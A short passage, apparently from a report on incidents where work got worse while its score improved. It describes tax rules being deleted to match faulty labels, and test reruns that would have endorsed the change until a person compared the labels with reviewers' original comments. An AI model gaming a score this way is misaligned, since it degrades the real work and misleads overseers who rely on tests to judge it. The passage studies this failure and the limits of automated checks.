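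The incidents are more convincing than these percentages because each shows a specific way that the work got worse while its score improved. They also show a limit of the mechanical safeguards. Deleting the tax rules improved agreement with the faulty labels, so rerunning the test cases would have confirmed the change instead of reversing it. Somebody had to compare the labels with the reviewers' original comments to find the fault.
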